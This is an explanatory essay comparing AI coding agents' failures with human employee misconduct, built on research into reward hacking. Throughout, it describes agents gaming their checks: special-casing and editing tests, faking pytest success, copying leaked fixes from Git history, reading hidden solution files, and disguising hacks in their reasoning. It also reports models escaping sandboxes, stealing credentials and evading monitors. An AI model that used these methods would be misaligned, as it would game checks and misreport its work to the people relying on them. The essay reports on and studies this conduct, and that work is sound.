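# Failures of AI agents that no human employee would commit

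## How managers predict people, and how AI agents are trained

AI agents are language models that ordinary software runs in a loop so that they can read files, run commands and complete tasks that take many steps. Companies now give them work that employees used to do, especially programming. Most of their failures are familiar, such as misunderstanding the job or writing code with bugs. A smaller number are hard to recognise from experience with people.

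In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) asked the model Claude Sonnet 3.7 to fix the part of Django (a common web framework) that connects to a MySQL database. They had planted a test that demanded two different outputs for the same input. The model wrote code that recognised the settings in that test, counted the calls, and returned a different database name on the second call.

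The instructions told the model to prioritize the written specification over the tests, and to stop and report any test that contradicted the specification. Reporting the test would have been honest, permitted and less work. A manager who found such code in an employee's files would look for a motive, but the usual motives don't explain it well.

Severe cases of this sort are uncommon in everyday use. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found that agents seriously overstated their success in about 2% of them and seriously evaded monitoring in about 2%. In December, *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reported that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat than earlier ones. At a 2% rate, though, a firm that runs thousands of sessions a week would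 still have many serious cases.

### What a manager goes by

Managerial intuition is the everyday psychology managers use to predict what employees will do from their motives, risks, character and past conduct. Managers assume that people who break rules gain something by it and fear being caught. Some criminologists have a formal version of this assumption, in which offenders weigh the reward of a crime against its effort and risk. Managers also assume that someone who has been careful for years will probably stay careful, and that most people won't do something their manager has plainly forbidden.

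*Occupational Fraud 2026*, from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, covers 2,402 cases, reported by fraud investigators, in which people defrauded their own employers. In 84% of the cases, the perpetrator had shown at least one behavioural warning sign, most often living beyond their means (39%) or money trouble (29%). In 45%, the perpetrator had trouble at work before or during the fraud, such as a poor evaluation or fear of losing the job.

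These figures somewhat overstate how well managers can predict fraud. The investigators answered the survey after they knew who was guilty, and the survey has no comparable figure for honest employees, many of whom also live beyond their means. Past conduct was a poor guide. Of the perpetrators, 85% had no known history of discipline for fraud, and 88% of the background checks that employers ran before hiring them found nothing. Motive is more predictable, but partly because ACFE counts only misconduct for personal enrichment.

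A manager who tries to foresee misconduct, or to make sense of it afterwards, is in effect asking four questions:

1. What would an employee gain by this?
2. What would they risk?
3. What earlier sign would warn of it?
4. Would an instruction stop it?

These questions are easy to answer for an embezzler. The embezzler gains money and risks losing the job, as 68% of the perpetrators in the ACFE cases did, and perhaps being convicted. The sign might be a car the embezzler couldn't afford on their salary. An instruction not to steal would probably do little, but a surprise audit might help a good deal. For the Django repair, it is hard to say even what the agent stood to gain.

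### Errors that cluster and errors that do not

Managers also rely on a pattern to anticipate honest mistakes. In their essay *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, Schneier and Sanders (2025) observe that people make errors at the edge of their knowledge and in clusters, so somebody who gets one calculus problem wrong will probably get others wrong. People make more errors when they are tired or distracted. Their errors also tend to come with signs of ignorance, because a person who is weak at calculus will often answer "I don't know".

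They argue that language models lack this pattern. A model's errors seem to be spread randomly across subjects, and it states them as confidently as correct answers. It may be as likely to make a mistake in calculus as to propose that cabbages eat goats. A firm that wants a model's help with a business problem therefore has to make sure both that it understands profit and, in their example, that it will not forget what money is.

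The essay argues from illustrations, and models have improved a great deal since January 2025. The claim that AI errors do not cluster also looks too strong. heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, an article on an international scientific assessment, says that models excel at complex tasks but still fail at some simple ones, including counting objects and reasoning about physical space. These errors do cluster, but on tasks where nobody would expect a competent colleague to fail, which is enough to make a manager's forecast unreliable.

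It also matters for safeguards, because people designed most of them around human errors and dishonesty. Double-entry bookkeeping records each transaction in two accounts that must agree, so a single error shows up as a difference. Casinos rotate their dealers because dealers make mistakes after too long at one task. Rotation also helps against fraud, since many schemes stay hidden only while the person running them is there to conceal them. Where employers rotated jobs or required vacations, ACFE found a median loss of $65,000 per fraud, compared with $128,000 elsewhere. The median was $84,000 with management review and $186,000 without it. Careful employers probably do many things right, so these controls may explain only part of the difference.

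Some of these safeguards work better on agents than others. An agent does not tire, and a second copy of the same model has the same dispositions as the one it replaces. Tests are a kind of double entry for programmers, but an agent that can edit both the program and the tests can make them agree by changing either one. Review helps more. When Zhong and colleagues had other models look for cheating in records of agents' work, the reviewers caught 86% to 89% of cases in short programming puzzles, but only 42% to 65% in large code bases. One reviewer accepted a wrong answer because the agent had explained it as "backward compatibility", a reason that a human programmer might well give in good faith.

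Some useful checks on AI models would be impractical with employees. Schneier and Sanders suggest asking a model the same question many times in slightly different words and combining the answers, but an employee would soon lose patience with the repetition.

### The agent loop

The language model inside an agent does one thing: it takes in a text and returns a continuation. It never acts by itself. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, calls the ordinary software around the model the harness, and describes the loop that it runs:

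1. The harness starts a history, which at first contains only the task.
2. It sends the history to the model, along with a list of tools, such as opening a file or running a command.
3. If the model's response requests a tool, the harness runs it, adds the output to the history and returns to step 2.
4. If the response requests no tool, the harness treats it as the final answer and stops.

When an agent has to repair a program, the model's first response may be a request to open a file. In the next round, the history includes the file, and the model responds with an edit, then with a request to run the tests. The harness runs them, adds to the history that two failed, and starts another round.

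At each step, the model can draw only on this history and its parameters, the billions of numbers, set during training, that determine its output. It has no salary or career at stake, and no record of last week's reprimand unless the harness saved one and put it into the text. So the question of what an employee would risk has no obvious equivalent for an agent, although a model that learned from human writing may well write as if it had something to lose.

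### Three stages of training

Developers set the parameters in three stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token, typically a word or part of a word, in an enormous body of text. The model gains its knowledge of languages, programming and human conduct, including the excuses people make, in this stage. The second stage is imitation, in which developers show the model examples of good answers and train it to produce similar ones. The last stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, something scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

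People's ratings can supply the training score, and the early ChatGPT owed much of its success to this method, but ratings are slow and expensive to collect. A verifiable reward is a training score from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, wrote in a comment reposted by Willison (2026) that unit tests give a yes or a no, whereas the quality of writing is much harder to judge.

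According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, much of OpenAI's progress from GPT-1 to GPT-4 came from a millionfold increase in pre-training. Developers have since turned to large amounts of reinforcement learning on top of a pre-trained model.

Gui describes building programming exercises from public code repositories in which somebody once fixed a bug. The model gets the code as it was just before the fix, along with a description of the bug. The score comes from hidden tests that fail on the old code and pass on the repaired code.

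Developers use such tests as a proxy for a correct repair, but no set of tests fully captures correctness. Reward hacking means passing the check that scores the work without achieving the work's purpose, in training or in later use. An agent can delete a test, or make the program exit early and report success. It can also special-case the test, as in the Django repair, by writing code that recognises the test's input and returns the expected answer without computing it.

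Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, predates language models. It holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, as when schools teach to the test. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect in coding agents. It gave them 30 programming tasks with visible tests for single features and hidden tests that combined those features. Nearly all agents came close to a full score on the visible tests. The pass rate of one popular agent, Claude Code, was 43 to 48 percentage points lower on the hidden tests. The paper counts the whole gap as reward hacking. That seems too broad, because a program whose parts do not fit together may simply be a bad program, and weaker models had larger gaps.

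### What a high score strengthens

In a simple form of reinforcement learning, each attempt changes the parameters by

η × (R − b) × ∇ log p(attempt)

Here R is the attempt's score, and b is the average score of the model's attempts at the same task. The term p(attempt) is the probability that the model produces this attempt, and ∇ log p(attempt) is the direction to move the parameters to make the attempt more likely. The small number η sets the size of the step.

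Suppose a model tries a task eight times, scoring 1 if it passes the tests and 0 if it fails. Two attempts repair the program and pass, one passes by special-casing the tests, and five fail, so the average score is 3/8. Training weights each attempt by how far its score is from the average. Each passing attempt, including the special-cased one, becomes more likely with a weight of 5/8, and each failure becomes less likely with a weight of 3/8. If the task is so hard that no attempt repairs the program, only the special-cased attempt passes. The average drops to 1/8, and training makes only that attempt more likely, with a weight of 7/8.

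The second case can be realistic. Gui notes that a model learns little from tasks it always solves or always fails (in the formula, R − b is then zero) and more from tasks at the edge of its ability. Shortcuts also help most on those tasks. The score usually comes only once, at the end of an attempt, and training applies it to every step, including the mistaken ones. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, Karpathy complains about this and calls reinforcement learning terrible, though he thinks everything else is much worse.

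The formula does not include the model's reason for making the attempt. Training strengthens whatever preceded a high score, whether or not the model has anything like a desire for one. An employee's bonus works because the employee wants money and can foresee getting it, whereas a training score is used to change the model's parameters directly, after the attempt. Alex Turner made this point in a 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*, where he wrote that "reward chisels cognitive grooves into an agent". On his account, a model rewarded for picking up trash acquires routines for recognising and grabbing trash, but does not necessarily acquire a desire for reward.

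The writer Gwern Branwen, cited in the online forum question *When is reward ever the optimization target?*, argued against Turner that reward is the optimization target for a broad range of reinforcement learning methods.

Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris's *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025) treats training as a process that selects patterns of computation by the behaviour they cause. Their example is a coding agent whose score depends partly on how many tests it passes. Some of the tests are erroneous, so a model motivated only to pass the correct ones could score higher by passing the erroneous ones too. A model that passes both might seek reward for its own sake, seek a high score in order to gain influence later, or follow a patchwork of habits, some as small as closing every bracket it opens.

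These models could look exactly alike during training. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up by Mallen, stresses that near-identical behaviour in training can still lead to radically different outcomes in use, depending on what drove that behaviour. This makes it hard to infer an agent's character from its record. Managers have the same difficulty with people, as the clean histories of most fraudsters show, but they can at least guess at motives from a lifetime of living among other people.

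### When a failure has no human counterpart

AI agents learn differently from people but can still fail in the same ways, so knowing how they learn is not enough to tell which of their failures no person would commit. A failure has no human counterpart if the act gains nothing an employee would take that risk for, or if the input that triggers it would not prompt a person to do the same.

Both conditions rule out many cases. In one of the sessions that Zhang examined, an agent that was updating a set of tests deleted one it had failed to convert, then reported the tests as converted. This case fails the first condition, because many employees have wanted to look finished by the end of the day and the risk is modest. Sensitivity to wording is not enough to meet the second. Schneier and Sanders point out that small changes of wording can change a model's answers, but that the phrasing of a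 poll question also changes people's answers. Their better example is a model that answered dangerous questions, such as how to build a bomb, when the questioner drew the words as pictures made of typed symbols. No human expert would find the request more acceptable in that form.

Agents' failures have to be compared with what employees actually do, not with what people expect of AI. Each kind of failure has to be judged separately, and some will turn out to be ones that employees also commit. The Django repair is a borderline case. A programmer with a deadline might well special-case a test that kept failing, but would be unlikely to do so after being told in writing to report the test as broken and stop.

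## Rewriting or special-casing tests so that they pass

A software test is a small program that runs the code under test on a chosen input, compares the output with an expected value, and fails if the two differ. A test runner, such as pytest for Python, runs all the tests, prints a report and exits with a number, where 0 means success. An agent that can write files can interfere with any of these steps.

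The crudest way for an agent to get past a failing test is to delete or edit it. Zhong and colleagues planted a faulty test in scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, and told Claude Sonnet 3.7 in capital letters not to modify the tests. The faulty line required two objects to be different. The model changed it to require that they be the same, and added a comment correctly explaining why the original line could not be right. It was supposed to report the fault and leave the test unchanged.

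When an agent special-cases a test, it changes the program and leaves the test as it is. GPT-4.1, working on the documentation tool Sphinx, wrote code that checked for the exact name used in a test and returned the string the test required. An agent can also tamper with how values are compared. One Django test required a single value to equal two different strings, so GPT-5 wrapped the value in an object that compares as equal to any string, which made both comparisons true.

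Other methods bypass the comparison. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) describes programs that exit with the success code before pytest has recorded a failure, and configuration files that turn failures into passes in pytest's report.

In the most laborious case, Zhao and colleagues asked the coding agent Codex to write a C compiler. The agent ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored their output in a 2,900-line lookup table. Its "compiler" found each program in the table and produced code that printed the stored output. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones.

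Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search software around the agent kept whichever version did best on the visible tests, so it dropped the real compiler in favour of the table the agent wrote later.

Different models tend to cheat in different ways. Zhong and colleagues classified the cheating they caught on large code bases with contradictory tests. Claude models and Qwen3-Coder had edited the tests in more than 79% of these cases, while OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 used several methods. These differences affect how well a safeguard works, because making the test files read-only stops an agent from editing them but does not prevent special-casing.

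### One faulty test

Suppose a specification asks for a function that returns the square of a number, and somebody mistypes one of its three tests. The tests expect 4 for an input of 2, 10 for an input of 3, and 25 for an input of 5. The specification requires 9 for an input of 3, so a correct function fails. The agent adds one line:

```python
def square(n):
    if n == 3: return 10   # the added line
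    return n * n
```

All three tests now pass, including the one that failed before the change. But the function used to square every number correctly, and now it returns 10 for 3. The tests won't catch this error because one of them checks for 10. An honest agent would have left the function alone and reported that the test contradicts the specification.

Suppose a developer uses this task for training without noticing the typo. The model makes eight attempts, each of which scores 1 if all the tests pass and 0 otherwise. One attempt adds the line and scores 1. The other seven leave the function correct and score 0, even if they point out the faulty test.

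Group-relative training, a widely used form of reinforcement learning, takes the difference between an attempt's score and the group's average, as in the simpler formula above, and also divides it by the spread of the scores:

advantage = (R − mean) / standard deviation

The mean reward is 1/8, or 0.125, and the standard deviation is √(0.125 × 0.875), or about 0.331. The special-cased attempt therefore gets an advantage of about +2.65, and each honest attempt gets about −0.38. Training raises the probability of the one attempt that broke the function and lowers the probability of the seven that got it right.

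Dividing by the spread gives rare successes more weight. If three of the eight attempts had passed, each of the three would have had an advantage of only about +1.29, so a cheat counts for roughly twice as much when it is the only attempt that passes. Once all eight attempts special-case the test, training on this task no longer strengthens or weakens the habit.

As with the simpler formula, the model's reason for adding the line plays no part in the calculation.

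### Whether training really works this way

The example depends on tests that a wrong program can pass, and these seem to be common. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) instructed three leading models to cheat on 1,860 agent tasks from five public collections. The models found ways to pass 22% of the tasks without solving them. This figure measures how many tasks they could cheat on rather than how likely they are to cheat without being told to.

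Qwen Team's *The Verification Horizon* (2026) examines one model's behavior during training on software repairs. An automated review found that the model tampered with tests in 3.7% of attempts and with the scripts that run them in 8.3%. In 30% of attempts, it fitted its code too closely to the tests it could see.

The model passed 60% of the time overall, but only 47% of the time when it tampered with tests and 41% when it tampered with the scripts. Training could still reward tampering despite these lower pass rates, because group-relative training compares attempts at the same task. If the model tampers mostly on tasks it can't solve, tampering could still beat the alternatives on those tasks. The developers had also blocked some of the easier shortcuts.

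In a more direct experiment, Hu and colleagues trained four small open models on 1,461 hard programming problems, using group-relative training and a check that an agent could fool. A stricter check, which had no effect on training, recorded whether the programs really worked. When the prompt described three ways to fool the first check, the pass rate on that check rose during training but stayed near zero on the stricter one. Forbidding the tricks in the prompt delayed and reduced the cheating but did not prevent it.

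The same thing happened when the prompt didn't mention cheating and the models had only read about the tricks in earlier training documents.

Other attempts to reproduce the effect have had mixed success. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that getting models to learn cheating through reinforcement learning was harder than expected, even with about 750 problems and 26 kinds of exploit. The research group suspects that its Qwen 3 models tend not to carry the habit from one problem to the next. This is consistent with how reinforcement learning works, because training can only strengthen behavior that a model already tries. Even if a problem has an exploitable test, training has no cheating to reward unless at least one of the model's attempts special-cases that test.

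### How often agents do it

The behaviour drew wide attention in mid-2025, when METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). In one of METR's tests, OpenAI's o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics chip. Its code searched the scoring program's memory for the correct answer, which the scorer had already computed, and returned that. It also disabled the timing mechanism, so the program seemed almost infinitely fast.

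o3 cheated in only 0.7% of runs on one large set of tasks. On a set where it could see the whole scoring function, cheating was more than 43 times as common, and on one task there it cheated in every run. METR asked o3 ten times whether its plan for the graphics program was what the user intended. It answered "no" ten times.

Instructions not to cheat had little effect on o3 in one task that METR ran 20 times per prompt. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reproduces the figures. o3 cheated in 80% of runs both with the original prompt and when told not to cheat. It cheated in 95% when told to use only methods that the task's designer likely intended, and in 70% when the prompt presented the work as a contribution to Alzheimer's research and asked for no shortcuts. Differences of this size could easily be chance with so few runs, but no prompt came close to stopping the cheating.

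METR searched for cheating by hand and with another model, and expected that it had missed some. Zhong and colleagues designed ImpossibleBench, which appeared a few months later, to avoid this problem. They took existing programming tasks and altered the tests to contradict the specification, either by changing one expected value, as in the example of the square, or by adding a duplicate test with a different expected answer. A program that follows the specification can't pass these tests, so every pass involves cheating. For the tasks on real software projects, they confirmed that both the original fix and the unfixed code failed.

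GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the software-project tasks in which one expected value in the tests had been changed, but on only 2.9% of short puzzles altered in the same way. On projects where a test had a duplicate that contradicted it, GPT-5 cheated 54% of the time, Claude Opus 4.1 50% and o3 49%.

How often the models cheated on the puzzles depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. GPT-5 cheated on 92% of the puzzles with contradictory tests when given a loose prompt, but on only 1% when a strict prompt told it to stop and explain any flawed test rather than shape the code to pass it. The strict prompt reduced o3's rate from more than 85% to 33%. The loosest prompt asked the model to pass all the tests, so some of that cheating could be seen as following instructions, but both models still cheated more than 85% of the time when that request was removed.

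On the software projects, a similarly strict prompt only reduced GPT-5's rate from 66% to 54%. One reason may be that the harness made it hard to stop. It required the agents to continue for a fixed number of turns and returned the failures each time they submitted work that failed. An employee who reported a broken test and kept getting the same work back might also give in eventually.

When the researchers let agents submit a phrase that called for a human and ended the task at once, GPT-5's cheating rate fell to 9% and o3's to 12%. The option made much less difference to Claude Opus 4.1. A good part of the cheating by OpenAI's models therefore came from the design of the loop, and a manager would have prevented most of it by providing a proper way to raise problems.

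Newer models still cheat on tests. In August 2026, *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) reran ImpossibleBench on GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and two leading Chinese models. The models cheated on 78% to 100% of the impossible tasks. This doesn't show a rise since 2025, because the rate depends so much on the prompt and the harness. On EvilGenie, another test of reward hacking, the same four models cheated at most 2% of the time. A model's cheating rate therefore means very little without a description of the task.

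In SpecBench, the May 2026 benchmark where the fake compiler appeared, Zhao and colleagues found that the gap between scores on visible and hidden tests grows with program size. Among the worst tenth of runs, it widened by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code. The largest gap was 21 points for programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points for those above 25,000.

Deliberate exploits such as the lookup table were rare. More often, an agent built parts that worked separately but not together. One database program correctly joined tables, grouped rows and filtered groups when a test involved only one of these operations, and it passed every visible test. It passed only 35% of the hidden tests because its grouping code could not find columns from a joined table.

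The database's gap narrowed from 35 points to 9 when the agents were shown tests that combined features, so that they could see what was missing. But a larger set of visible tests widened the compiler's gap by 25 points.

### What happens when someone forbids it

Roth and colleagues provide the clearest measurement of a ban's effect. They added a folder named "admin" to each of 89 programming tasks, containing the correct solution and the tests that would score the work. Software recorded any access to these files, so nobody had to judge afterwards whether an agent had cheated. Five models each attempted the tasks with no warning, and again under four instructions that ranged from vague to explicit. The table shows the share of runs in which the agent opened or changed the planted files.

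| Model | No warning | Avoid any "hacking vulnerability" | Avoid an unnamed leak | Do not access solution or test files | Do not read the folder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 5.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 2.3% | 1.1% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 2.3% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 5.7% | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 52.3% | 7.0% | 16.3% |

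Most of these models respond to a ban much as an employee would, and they comply better when the instruction describes the shortcut more precisely. That is a large change from o3 a year earlier, although the tasks differ. The vague warning matters most in practice, because a manager can forbid cheating in general but can't list every way to cheat. That warning cut the cheating rate by only about half for four of the models.

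The rates without a warning overstate the misconduct, because a note in the folder described its contents but did not forbid anyone to look. In one such run, Claude Opus 5 read the tests, said so in its final report and offered to redo the work without them. A conscientious contractor who found the answers in the project folder would do roughly the same.

Gemini 3.1 Pro's behavior is harder to explain. It cheated more with the vague warning than without it, and naming the folder worked less well than describing the files in it. In one run with the vague warning, it considered whether using the solution might be an exploit, decided that it was "valid problem-solving", and copied the code. GLM-5.2 found a loophole in the strictest rule, as people also do when they want something. The rule prohibited reading the folder, so the model reasoned that running the scripts inside might be acceptable.

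Among runs with the vague warning, half of the first accesses came in the first quarter of the run, earlier than one would expect from a worker who cheats only after honest efforts fail. But agents look through files at the start of almost any task, so the early timing may be partly due to ordinary exploration.

### Small cheats and bad character

A manager who catches an employee inventing small expenses will probably not put that employee in charge of the accounts, because someone who cheats in small things seems likely to cheat in large ones. Cawley's headline contains the same inference about AI models. The inference is less reliable for people than most managers suppose. In the 1920s, the psychologists Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave thousands of schoolchildren chances to cheat, lie and steal, and found that honesty in one setting only weakly predicted honesty in another.

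There is experimental evidence that models that learn to cheat on coding tasks sometimes misbehave elsewhere too. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model on real coding tasks in which it could cheat. Once it had learned to cheat, it behaved badly in unrelated tests. According to *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, which summarises the work, this included sabotage and cooperation with malicious actors. Rogero adds that further training on people's ratings removed the bad behaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks. A manager would therefore have learned little about how this model worked by interviewing it.

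One way to limit the spread from cheating to other misconduct was to tell the model during training that cheating was allowed, a method called inoculation prompting. This is odd because a special-cased attempt that is the only one in its group to pass gets the same group-relative advantage, +2.65, whether or not the prompt permitted cheating. The model still learns from successful cheats, but less of the other misconduct follows.

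A plausible explanation is that a model has learned from human writing what sort of character cheats against instructions, and that rewarding the cheating also strengthens that character's other traits. If the instructions permit the hack, writing the same code is compliance rather than cheating. People make a similar distinction when they trust a colleague who bluffs at poker. In a related experiment described by Anthropic, researchers trained a model on examples of test hacking in which the prompts asked for it, and the model did not learn to hack.

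Rogero says the reasons for the effect are poorly understood. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) raises the possibility that common interventions hide emergent misalignment, so that the wider misconduct survives but appears only in particular contexts.

The spread is also less regular than the Anthropic result suggests. Golechha, Black and Bloom repeated the experiment with four open models at the UK AI Security Institute, in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. All four models learned to cheat under most training settings when the prompt described the cheats and asked the models not to use them. Two of the four learned the cheats when they knew of them only from earlier training documents.

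The resulting misconduct varied widely between tests. One version of the small model Olmo 7B misbehaved in 65% of runs of a test about framing a colleague, but in only 2.5% of answers to a set of general questions. In two of the models, reading the documents about cheating raised the overall rate of misconduct even before they received any reward for cheating. Reading about cheating, rather than cheating itself, may therefore have caused some of the misconduct.

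Anthropic took the experiment further in August 2026. *Anthropic Deliberately Trained an Extremely Misaligned, Reward-Seeking AI* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that the company's researchers trained a large model on many real training tasks that it could cheat on. They thought an ordinary training run could plausibly look like this without Anthropic's efforts to prevent reward hacking. In simulations, the model broke out of its restricted environment, stole credentials and attacked other systems to get an answer key. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward, and it gave advice on building biological weapons when a researcher asked.

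OpenAI defines reward-seeking as pursuing what the grader rewards instead of what the designers intended. Joint work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which studies deception in AI models, indicates that reinforcement learning can increase reward-seeking over the course of training. A manager would find such a model easier to understand than one with a set of blind habits, because it would have something like a motive and the manager could predict that it would cheat where a grader would reward it.

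Small cheats are therefore some evidence that a model will commit larger ones, but the strength of that evidence depends on facts about its training that a manager can't see. Two models with the same record of special-casing tests could behave differently in everything else because one sentence in their training prompts differed. An employee's record is also incomplete, but a manager can usually ask the employee whether anyone had given permission.

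### People who cheat on tests

Volkswagen special-cased a test on a large scale, as the agent does with the number 3. For several years, until US regulators exposed it in 2015, the company sold diesel cars with software that recognised an official emissions test, partly from the position of the steering wheel. The software ran the pollution controls in full during the test and cut them back on the road, where some models emitted up to 40 times the nitrogen oxides that US rules allowed. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

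Human programmers also tamper with tests, usually in milder ways. When a test keeps failing and a release is due, someone may disable it and promise to return to it later. Pytest has a built-in marker for skipping tests. Special-casing alone is therefore not a failure unique to AI.

People who rig tests usually have a clear reason. Volkswagen could sell diesel cars in the United States that would otherwise have failed the tests, and a programmer can get a release out. An agent in use gains nothing comparable, because the tests it passes there do not normally feed back into its training. METR makes this point about its own evaluations, where o3 received no reward for a high score. The model had probably learned the habit in training and carried it over. An employee may also keep a habit from an old job after the reason for it has gone, but would usually drop it when told that the new employer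 forbids it. Reward-seeking models may still gain something from rigging tests in use, if they treat any score as worth having.

Volkswagen pleaded guilty in the United States in 2017 and paid billions of dollars in penalties, and American courts sent two of its employees to prison. A programmer who disables a test risks little more than an awkward conversation, and an agent has nothing comparable at stake. But Volkswagen's employees went ahead despite the severe risks, which limits how much this difference in stakes can explain.

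The cases differ more clearly in whether anyone concealed what was done. Volkswagen hid its software and gave regulators false explanations for more than a year after independent researchers had measured high emissions on the road. A disabled test is usually visible, since pytest counts it as skipped in the report. Agents sometimes hide what they have done and sometimes leave it visible, but not always in the way a person would. In the code for the graphics chip, o3 left a comment explaining that the program returned the scorer's own answer whenever it could find it. A programmer dishonest enough to write that code would not have explained it in a comment.

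Models are not reliably this open. When the prompt did not mention cheating in experiments by Hu and colleagues, the written reasoning of the two Qwen models hid or disguised about 30% of their hacks, and that of the other two models hid or disguised nearly all of them. Nobody had rewarded the models for concealment. One of the Qwen models could still identify the tricks as reward hacks when asked, but described its own use of them as preventing reward hacking, a more literal self-justification than most people would offer.

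An explicit ban doesn't always stop people either. Volkswagen used software of a kind that US law already prohibited. Still, a manager can usually guess when a ban will fail, because people who break one usually have a strong incentive. Incentives don't explain the results for agents. GPT-5 obeyed a strict instruction on nearly all the puzzles but broke a similar one on half of the software projects. When told not to read the folder, three of Roth and colleagues' five models never opened it, while Gemini opened it in about one run in six, though it had no more to gain than the others.

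There is little direct evidence of how people behave in the same position. METR pays human testers to attempt its tasks, with more money for higher scores, and knew of only one who had cheated in the way the models did. It also notes that people have easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, which it saw on rare occasions. If those were closed off, more people might tamper with the scoring. ImpossibleBench had no human group, so it doesn't show how many programmers would special-case a contradictory test after being told to stop and report it.

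The comparison with humans supports two differences reasonably well. Agents cheat even when they have nothing to gain and an honest report would be enough, and a plain instruction not to cheat can stop one model completely while barely affecting another. Some agents are also strangely open about cheating by human standards, but this may not last. METR warned in 2025 that punishing a model whenever a monitor catches it cheating could teach it to cheat in ways the monitor can't detect.

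## Searching for the answer key instead of solving the problem

An agent can pass a test without tampering with it by finding a correct answer that somebody else wrote. Hidden tests don't detect this, because a copied fix works as well as an original one.

### How the fix gets left behind

Programmers keep a project's history in Git, which stores a snapshot of all the files each time somebody records a change. To turn an old bug into a training task, developers copy the project with its history and rewind it to the snapshot just before the repair. As Gui explains, rewinding only moves a label that marks the current snapshot. The later snapshots stay on the disk until a cleanup deletes them, and the cleanup keeps recent ones by default. The folder with the bug can therefore also contain the finished repair and a note describing the repair.

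An audit in *Avalon-M1* (2026) found leaked solutions in several public collections of training tasks. SWE-Gym and OpenSWE included each project's full commit history, including the fix. In 519 of 2,698 MiMo coding tasks, the finished code was still on the project's main branch.

Models exploit these leaks. Agents in *LEGO-RL* (2026) read the project history in 4.6% to 20.5% of cases before the developers blocked access. *Maco-RL* (2026) describes a model that looked up the recorded fix for a Django bug, changed the faulty function to match and checked the result. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) says that a model trained on tasks that still include the later snapshots tends to earn its reward by looking at them.

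In the training run that *The Verification Horizon* examined, agents retrieved a ready-made solution in 4.3% of attempts. Those attempts passed 72% of the time, compared with 60% overall. Those tasks may have been easier than average, so the gap is only a rough measure of how much retrieving the solution helped. Agents searched the project history in 21% of attempts, but these passed slightly less often than average, probably because Qwen Team had already removed the later snapshots from it.

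Agents can also look elsewhere for the answers when these are removed from the history. *Avalon-M1* reports that agents in 24 of 66 OpenSWE sessions fetched the project or the fix from GitHub, where the original projects are published, after the history was cleaned. In another collection, 11 of the 19 full scores came from downloads.

Developers can instead give copied answers a score of zero, as Xiaomi does in *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) when a grader confirms that an attempt relied on a leaked answer. In the earlier example, where three of eight attempts passed, one of them by cheating, the cheating attempt scored 5/8 above the average. Rescoring it to zero lowers the average to 2/8 and puts that attempt 2/8 below it, so training makes the cheating less likely. Xiaomi detected reward hacking in fewer than 2% of attempts throughout its final training run.

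Qwen Team got a similar result by penalising suspicious searches. Across three benchmarks, the share of attempts that triggered its monitor fell from 38% to 1.3%, while the share that passed without triggering it rose from 40% to 61%. But the team used the same kind of monitor to penalise searches and to measure the result, so some of the improvement could come from suspicious searches that the monitor misses.

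### Twenty tasks with the answers removed

Gui tested whether released models keep searching when there is nothing to find. The 20 repair tasks came from the Linux kernel, the video software FFmpeg and the compiler project LLVM, all large open-source projects. Eight models from five Chinese developers attempted each task three times, as did Claude Opus 4.8 as a baseline. Gui removed the later snapshots, cut off the internet and made the files read-only, so a model could only study the code and propose a repair.

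The models usually began with an honest attempt and started searching when it stalled. Gui grades the searches by how far they go beyond what an engineer would normally look at:

- **Low:** the agent looks for versions of the project newer than the one it was given, in the history or online.
- **High:** it goes through Git's raw storage for snapshots that no label points to any more.
- **Critical:** it leaves the project and searches the rest of the disk for a newer copy or the hidden tests, or probes the limits of the sandbox.

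On the ten FFmpeg and LLVM tasks, Gui recorded searches in 43 of the 80 combinations of model and task. The two MiniMax models searched on nine of the ten tasks, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on six. Eight of the 43 came from one task, a fault in FFmpeg's build system, where Gui considers the models' checks of installed packages ordinary engineering. Without that task, the count is 35 of 72, and Kimi K2.7 Code did not search on any of the remaining nine.

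Models searched for the answer more often on harder tasks. Gui measures difficulty by the spread in a task's scores between attempts, which is greatest at the edge of a model's ability. Seven of the eight models searched on an LLVM task with a spread of 1.025, while two searched on one with a spread of 0.698. At least one model searched on 18 of the 20 tasks. The other two, correcting an email address in a copyright notice and adding a label to a file format, were trivial.

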